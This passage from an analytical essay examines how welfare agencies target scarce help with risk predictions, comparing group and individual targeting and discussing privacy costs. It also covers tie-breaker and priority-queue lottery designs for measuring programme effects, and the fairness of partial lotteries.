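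But adding one point of capacity and one point of explained variation can have very different costs. In a service with a million new jobseekers a year, a point of capacity means 10,000 more places every year, while a point of explained variation might require only one more database. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave agencies to work out these costs. They also find that a four-level decision tree reached only 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off than their complex model, so an office could use a score that caseworkers can read and spend the savings on places.

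None of this shows that reaching more of the worst-off would put more people into work, as the Flemish counselling results illustrate.

Better prediction can also take time. In simulations of 10,000 people over six periods, *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) finds that delaying help to improve predictions can reduce the total benefit when inequality is high. A large budget also favours acting early.

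*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* replaces the normal curves with an agency's own records. An analyst calculates the best result the agency could achieve with each combination of places, data and help per person, and compares costs. At the best combination for a given budget, the last euro spent on each adds the same amount to the result. In the example with 50 places, the office should buy ten more places unless they cost more than 1.7 times as much as the better score. With 300 places, it should buy the better score unless that costs more than 2.5 times as much as the ten extra places.

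The paper applies this method to German employment services and to cash transfers in Ethiopia, where the choices include how many households to cover and how much to give each one. It concludes that the best investment depends on the programme and that no general theory can identify it in advance. This seems right, but any error in the assumed value of helping someone carries over into the method's results. In the German case, that value does not depend on what the help achieves, so the calculation cannot show whether the service should spend money on improving counselling or on providing more of it.

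### When whole groups are the better choice

In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) compare paying for individual predictions with sending help to the worst-off schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods. In their model, each person has a level of welfare between 0 and 1. Help raises it by a fixed amount but not above 1, so everyone gains equally except people already near 1, who gain less.

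In their simplest case, each chosen school helps all its pupils, and the share of pupils with little to gain is spread evenly across schools, from w(1 − g) to w(1 + g). Choosing whole schools is then sure to do at least as well as perfect individual predictions if

prediction's share of the budget ≥ w × [1 − g(1 − b)],

where b is the share of all pupils the full budget could help. Suppose 40% of pupils have little to gain and the budget could help a quarter of all pupils. If the share with little to gain runs from 20% to 60% across schools (g = 0.5), choosing schools is sure to win once prediction costs 25% of the budget. If it runs from 0% to 80% (g = 1), the threshold falls to 10%.

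Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with household incomes in American school districts, assuming prediction takes 20% of the budget. Choosing whole districts did better around Los Angeles and in New York State. Individual predictions did better in Utah, where inequality between the chosen districts was about a quarter of New York's.

A score built from existing records probably costs much less than 20% of a large programme's budget. If so, the case for targeting whole schools depends mainly on another assumption in the general model, that staff can already screen out most of the pupils who need no help. Teachers may be able to do this, but then someone is still choosing between individuals.

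### Knocking on doors in St. Louis

Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, study outreach workers who visit homes to tell tenants at risk of eviction about available help. They compare visiting every property in the riskiest neighbourhoods with visiting only the high-risk properties there. In their model, nobody knows which tenants need no help, so visiting a whole neighbourhood means spending time on many people who aren't at risk.

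Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 properties, ten of them high-risk, and travelling there takes as long as five visits. Including travel, visiting every property takes the time of 105 visits, while visiting only the ten high-risk ones takes the time of 15. Targeted outreach could therefore cover seven such neighbourhoods in the time it takes to visit every property in one. If half the properties were high-risk, it could cover only about two.

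When Mashiat and colleagues fitted their model to eviction records from St. Louis, high-risk properties were widely scattered, and individual targeting reached considerably more of them than choosing neighbourhoods did. The earlier model might suggest that choosing neighbourhoods would work well there, because St. Louis is one of the most segregated American cities. But a city can be highly segregated by race and income without its evictions being concentrated in a few places. This result is consistent with the one from Wisconsin, where a few schools had very high dropout rates.

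The study counts how many high-risk properties are reached, so it treats every visit to a high-risk property as equally useful. If a visit does little for tenants who already owe too much rent to catch up, targeting the highest-risk properties could prevent fewer evictions than the count suggests.

### The cost of privacy

Individual targeting also requires sensitive data, and the decisions can reveal who is poor. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) studies individual and group targeting under differential privacy, which adds random noise so that changing one person's data barely changes the results. The individual method adds noise to the counts used to set a single cut-off, and each person then learns privately whether they qualify. The group method adds noise to the statistics for each neighbourhood or school.

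The strength of the privacy protection hardly affects which method is better. In a large population, the noise added for privacy barely moves the cut-off, so the loss per person it causes shrinks towards zero. Choosing whole groups works better when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict.

However, the guarantee for individual targeting only stops people from learning about someone else through the decisions they themselves receive. It does not hide a benefit that neighbours can see. Help for a whole neighbourhood reveals less about each recipient, which gives an agency worried about stigma a reason to prefer it. The model's comparison of efficiency does not include this advantage.

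### If effects vary within groups

Jacobsen and Kohli make the same assumption about effects as Shirali and colleagues, who also extend their results to effects that fall gradually as welfare rises. Neither paper covers programmes like the New York reminders, where the people at highest risk gained least. For such a programme, choosing either the worst-off individuals or the worst-off schools could do worse than a lottery.

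An agency could instead choose the groups with the largest estimated effects. How well this works depends on how much of the variation in effects is between groups. Suppose effects average 5 points with a standard deviation of 4, and a quarter of their variance is between neighbourhoods. Neighbourhood averages would then have a correlation of 0.5 with individual effects. If the agency knew all the effects exactly, choosing the best fifth of neighbourhoods would produce an average gain of 7.8 points, compared with 10.6 for choosing the best fifth of individuals.

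Neighbourhood averages are also hard to estimate. With 400 trial participants in each neighbourhood, the standard error of each estimate would be about 5 points, while the true averages would have a standard deviation of only 2. The correlation would fall to about 0.19 and the average gain to 6.0 points, 1 point better than a lottery.

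## Collecting evidence on effects while still serving those in need

Strict risk-based targeting leaves no overlap in risk between people who get help and people who don't, so an agency that uses it can't learn from its records how much the programme helps the people it serves. A full trial would provide this evidence, but it would refuse help to some high-risk people while giving it to some low-risk people. Several designs lie between these two.

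The conflict between helping those in need and measuring the effects of that help is old. In the Lanarkshire milk experiment, which the statistician "Student" described in 1931, some schools gave the milk to the children who seemed to need it most. Owen and Varian (2018, published 2020) remark in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* that this may have been the best use of the milk, but it badly damaged the attempt to measure the milk's effect on children's health.

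### A lottery near the cut-off

Owen and Varian study tie-breaker designs, which give treatment to the people at the top of a ranking, withhold it from those at the bottom and assign it by lottery in between. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces the idea to a 1969 paper by Campbell, in which the lottery only broke ties between people with identical scores, as Kentucky's lottery did.

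Suppose an office has 100 places and 500 applicants ranked by risk. It gives places to the 80 people at highest risk and fills the other 20 by lottery from the next 60.

| Risk rank | People | Places | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| 81–140 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 141–500 | 360 | 0 | 0% |

If places went strictly by risk, everyone ranked 1 to 100 would get one. With the lottery, about 87 of them get a place, and the other 13 or so places go to people ranked 101 to 140, whose risk is only slightly lower.

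Comparing the 20 winners with the 40 losers gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect among people ranked 81 to 140. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) explains that with a strict cut-off instead of a lottery, an analyst can reliably estimate the effect only at the cut-off itself. As in Kentucky, the lottery helps the office decide whether to add or cut places, but it provides no direct evidence about effects on the 80 people at highest risk or the 360 at lowest risk.

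One round is also far too small to estimate the effect precisely. If about half of the applicants find work, the estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. After 50 such rounds with new applicants, the standard error would be about 2 points. The office could then also compare the effects in the upper and lower halves of the lottery group to see whether the effect rises or falls with risk. The difference between the two would have a standard error of about 4 points. Extending that trend to the top 80 would be a guess, particularly if the effect follows an inverted U.

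Owen and Varian show how much a wider lottery helps if half of the applicants get a place and the effect changes in a straight line with rank. When the lottery covers a share Δ of applicants in the middle, the design's efficiency relative to a strict cut-off is

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²).

This is 1.6 for a lottery among the middle third, 2.3 for the middle half and 4 for everyone, so a full trial can match the precision of a strict cut-off with a quarter as many people. These figures depend heavily on the straight-line assumption, which lets people outside the lottery contribute to the estimate.

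To learn about the effect on the top 80 without that assumption, the office has to leave some of them out. If it gave each of them a 90% chance of a place, it would turn away about eight per round. After 50 rounds, about 3,600 people would have received a place and 400 would not, enough to estimate the average effect in this group with a standard error of 2.6 points.

### A chance that rises with need

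Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, published in 2025, work out how to set such chances for everyone. Welle works for the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which supplied the data. Let p(x) be the chance of a place for someone with characteristics x, and u(x) the value that the agency puts on serving that person, such as their risk score. The method chooses p to minimise

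E[1/p(X) + 1/(1 − p(X))]

while keeping the average of p(X)u(X) above a level the agency chooses and the average of p(X) within the budget.

The expression in brackets measures how much each person adds to the error in the estimated average effect. It is 4 for someone with a 50% chance of a place, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. It rises so fast because when only one in a hundred similar people goes without help, that person has to represent all hundred. Raising a high-risk person's chance from 50% to 90% therefore improves targeting a lot for a moderate loss of precision, but raising it from 90% to 99% improves targeting only a little and loses much more precision. The best p(x) follows an S-shaped curve, low for people at low risk, steep around the cut-off and nearly flat at the top.

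Wilder and Welle tested the method on records of 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. In the housing group, the bad outcome was at least four emergency department visits within a year, which 54% had. In the jail group, it was a return to jail within a year, which 39% had. Wilder and Welle simulated the programme's effects, assuming that it prevented a tenth of bad outcomes at every level of risk. Other assumptions about effects gave similar results.

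Designs that target better need larger samples, with a full trial at one end of this trade-off and near-strict targeting at the other. A design could achieve 90% of the best possible targeting with about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as a full trial, whereas comparing people on either side of a strict cut-off took 4 to 10 times as many.

The 90% is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because a plain lottery also reaches many people in need. In the housing data, 54% of everyone had the bad outcome, so a lottery would achieve at least 54% of the best possible targeting. A design that achieves 90% therefore closes at most 78% of the gap between a lottery and the best possible targeting.

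The sample sizes are also those needed to estimate one average effect. By the standard formula, a trial that helped 30% of people leaving jail would need about 5,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of return to jail from 39% to 35%. The mixed design would therefore need roughly 8,500 to 17,000. Ranking people by effect would take many more. Wilder and Welle reply that finding out which programmes work may matter more than choosing the right participants. An agency mainly interested in people at high risk can also set each person's chance of being helped so as to estimate the effect in that group alone, which allows better targeting for the same precision.

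#### A trial across risk levels in Kansas

Johnson County, Kansas, has tested whether help works better for people at higher risk. Its mental health team could contact 100 people a month who had been in jail and had a history of mental health needs. In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) describe a field trial they designed partly to find out at what level of risk this outreach works best. A model predicted who would return to jail within a year. In a test on earlier records, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned within that time.

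In the trial, more than half of the highest-risk group returned to jail within a year. Outreach worked best for this group, affecting their use of mental health services, ambulance calls and contact with the criminal justice system. Targeting by risk therefore looks right for this programme, unlike for job search counselling in Flanders. The county could learn this only because the trial also included people at lower risk.

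#### Changing the chances as results arrive

Adaptive trials instead shift people towards whichever option seems to be working. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) re-analyses one in Jordan, where Caria and co-authors assigned 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians among four arms of a job-search programme. The algorithm updated the chances of assignment over time but kept each arm's chance at 5% or more, which preserved overlap. Adaptive assignment suits an agency that wants to maximise results and learns outcomes quickly. Wilder and Welle prefer fixed chances because social services often wait a long time for outcomes and can't easily keep changing their rules.

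### Randomising the queue instead of the place

Many services don't hand out all their places at once. People join a waiting list, and staff offer each flat or childcare subsidy to the highest-priority group first. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) adapt the earlier method to this system in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*.

1. The agency calculates each applicant's risk score on arrival.
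2. A lottery assigns the applicant to a queue, with better chances of a high-priority queue for people with higher scores.
3. When places become free, staff offer them to the top queue first, then to the next, and within each queue to whoever has waited longest.
4. At the end of the study, the analyst compares people with similar characteristics whom the lottery put in different queues.

Suppose a programme splits its applicants equally between two queues and has places for 60% of them. Everyone in the top queue gets a place, as does a fifth of the second queue. If high-risk applicants have an 80% chance of being in the top queue, their chance of a place is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 84%. Low-risk applicants, with a 20% chance of being in the top queue, have a 36% chance of a place. Without the lottery, high-risk applicants would have a 100% chance of a place and low-risk applicants a 20% chance.

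Now suppose 30% of the high-risk people in the top queue become homeless, compared with 38% of those in the second. The top queue raised their chance of a place by 80 percentage points and lowered homelessness by 8 points, so a place lowers homelessness by 8/0.8, or 10 points. This is the average effect among people who would get a place from the top queue but not from the second. It leaves out those who arrived when either queue would have got them a place.

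The analyst could estimate the effect for everyone by comparing people who got places with similar people who didn't, but only if arrival times are unrelated to how people would fare. This may not hold for housing, because more people may apply when times are hard. Lee and colleagues simulated a case in which the people who arrived first had the worst prospects, for reasons the data didn't record. Comparing people with and without places gave badly biased estimates when the design put most weight on need and the top queue had too few places. The comparison between queues remained unbiased.

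Lee and colleagues' main simulation uses records of 2,317 people from a large US county that assigns people to housing queues by a risk score. It assumes that housing lowers everyone's risk of homelessness within six months by 10 points. The results are presented as trade-off curves rather than a single figure. With places for half the people, their designs kept most of the targeting at what they call a "modest cost to variance relative to an RCT", and generally did better than two simpler ways of setting the chances of assignment. Comparing queues gave less precise estimates than the direct comparison, and precision fell further as the number of queues grew.

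The simulation probably understates the loss in targeting, because it leaves out people below the top three queues, who had almost no chance of housing. When everyone in the pool is at fairly high risk, replacing one person with another makes targeting only slightly worse. In simulations with a larger budget, even a plain lottery kept more than 95% of the value.

The method also assumes that outcomes depend on whether someone gets a place, not on when they get it. For someone sleeping outside, a six-month wait is itself harmful. If waiting worsens outcomes for people who eventually get housed, the comparison between queues will overstate the effect of housing, because it includes the harm from waiting in the harm from not getting a place.

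### Larger samples or better measurement

Once an agency has a lottery, it can spend its research money on more participants or on learning more about each one. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, by Giacomo Opocher, analyses this choice for a trait that affects who benefits but that ordinary records omit, such as motivation or business skill. The worst-case loss, relative to a rule that knows the trait exactly, is at most

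- A√(v/n) + σ₀ if the rule ignores the trait, and
- A√(v′/n) + Bρ if the rule uses an imperfect measure of it.

Here n is the number of people in the trial, v and v′ are the complexity of the two kinds of rule, σ₀ is how much effects vary between people with the same records, ρ is the typical error in the measure, and A and B are constants. Adding participants shrinks only the first term in each line. A large trial therefore can't make up for leaving out a trait that strongly affects the benefit, and measuring a trait that hardly affects it only makes the rule more complicated. Averaging several ratings reduces ρ, but not below any bias that the raters share.

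Opocher applies this to the Indian trial of grants to small-business owners, in which neighbours ranked one another's prospects. Opocher assumes that each participant costs $0.75 and each ranking of a participant costs $0.25. The last column compares profits under the resulting rule with profits under a rule based on age and education, learned from 794 people without rankings.

| Budget | Best number of rankings per person | People in the trial | Gain in average profits |
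|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 2 | 480 | 2% |
| $800 | 2 | 640 | 3% |
| $1,000 | 4 | 571 | 3% |
| $1,200 | 4 | 685 | 4% |
| $1,400 | 4 | 793 | 4% |

Even with the smallest budget, two rankings for each of 480 people were worth more than 314 extra participants. If a ranking cost more than a participant, two rankings per person were best at every budget. The exact numbers are uncertain because the gains are small and only about 450 people in the trial got a grant.

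The assumed costs also leave out the grants, which came to about $33 per participant. If the research budget had to cover them, $10,000 would pay for 293 people without rankings or 285 with four rankings each, so the rankings would add little to the cost. Similarly, an employment office running a costly programme could ask two caseworkers to rate each jobseeker's motivation before the lottery. This would cost little compared with the counselling and would record some of what caseworkers know that isn't in the database.

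### Whether lotteries for scarce help are fair

The most obvious objection to a lottery is that it can turn away someone in serious trouble and help someone who needs it less. Wilder and Welle accept that officials may be justifiably reluctant to do this, even to gather evidence. The agency has to refuse somebody anyway, but this only partly answers the objection, because it doesn't justify refusing the person at higher risk.

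Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries as fair, whether or not anyone learns from them. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to a good because of need, desert or merit, and that a slightly stronger claim should not cancel a slightly weaker one. If two patients need one kidney and their chances of survival with it are 51% and 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it, while a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both a chance.

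Brad Hooker objects that when claims are very unequal, with chances of 99% and 1%, it would seem very unfair for the second patient to win. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which serves people with the strongest claims first and draws lots only among those near the cut-off, much like the example with 80 and 20 places.

They also argue that risk scores are too uncertain to justify a strict cut-off. Using Swiss unemployment records from 2003, they chose a quarter of jobseekers by predicted risk. Of those chosen, 63% stayed unemployed for at least a year, compared with 44% of all jobseekers. Giving half the places to the people at highest risk and the rest by lottery to people near the cut-off reduced the share of those chosen who stayed unemployed by only 0.8%. Another version trained 11 models on different random halves of the data, gave places to everyone selected by all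 the models, and held a lottery among people selected by only some of them. That lottery is easier to defend to a jobseeker than a strict cut-off, because a small change in the data could have reversed the decision.

Partial lotteries may also help people who apply to several programmes. If all the programmes use similar scores, the same person may just miss the cut-off every time. In simulations with more than two agencies, partial lotteries that lowered expected value by about 2% reduced the share of people refused everywhere by more than 20%.

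Jain and colleagues argue that relying on caseworkers' inconsistency to give people a chance of help doesn't spread refusals fairly, because the inconsistency can follow social biases. It is also of little use as evidence, because nobody knows what chance each person had.

These arguments support lotteries among people with similar claims, but they don't justify refusing one in ten of the people at highest risk, which an agency has to do to learn how much the programme helps that group. The agency has to justify those refusals by the benefit to later applicants, and the people it refuses can object that they are going without help for the sake of others. The objection is strong for emergency housing, where a refusal can leave someone on the street. It is much weaker for a training course that may keep people out of work for months, because the agency doesn't know whether the people it turns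 away are losing anything. In either case, the agency owes the people it refuses a trial large enough to measure the programme's effect and a commitment to change its targeting if the results count against it.
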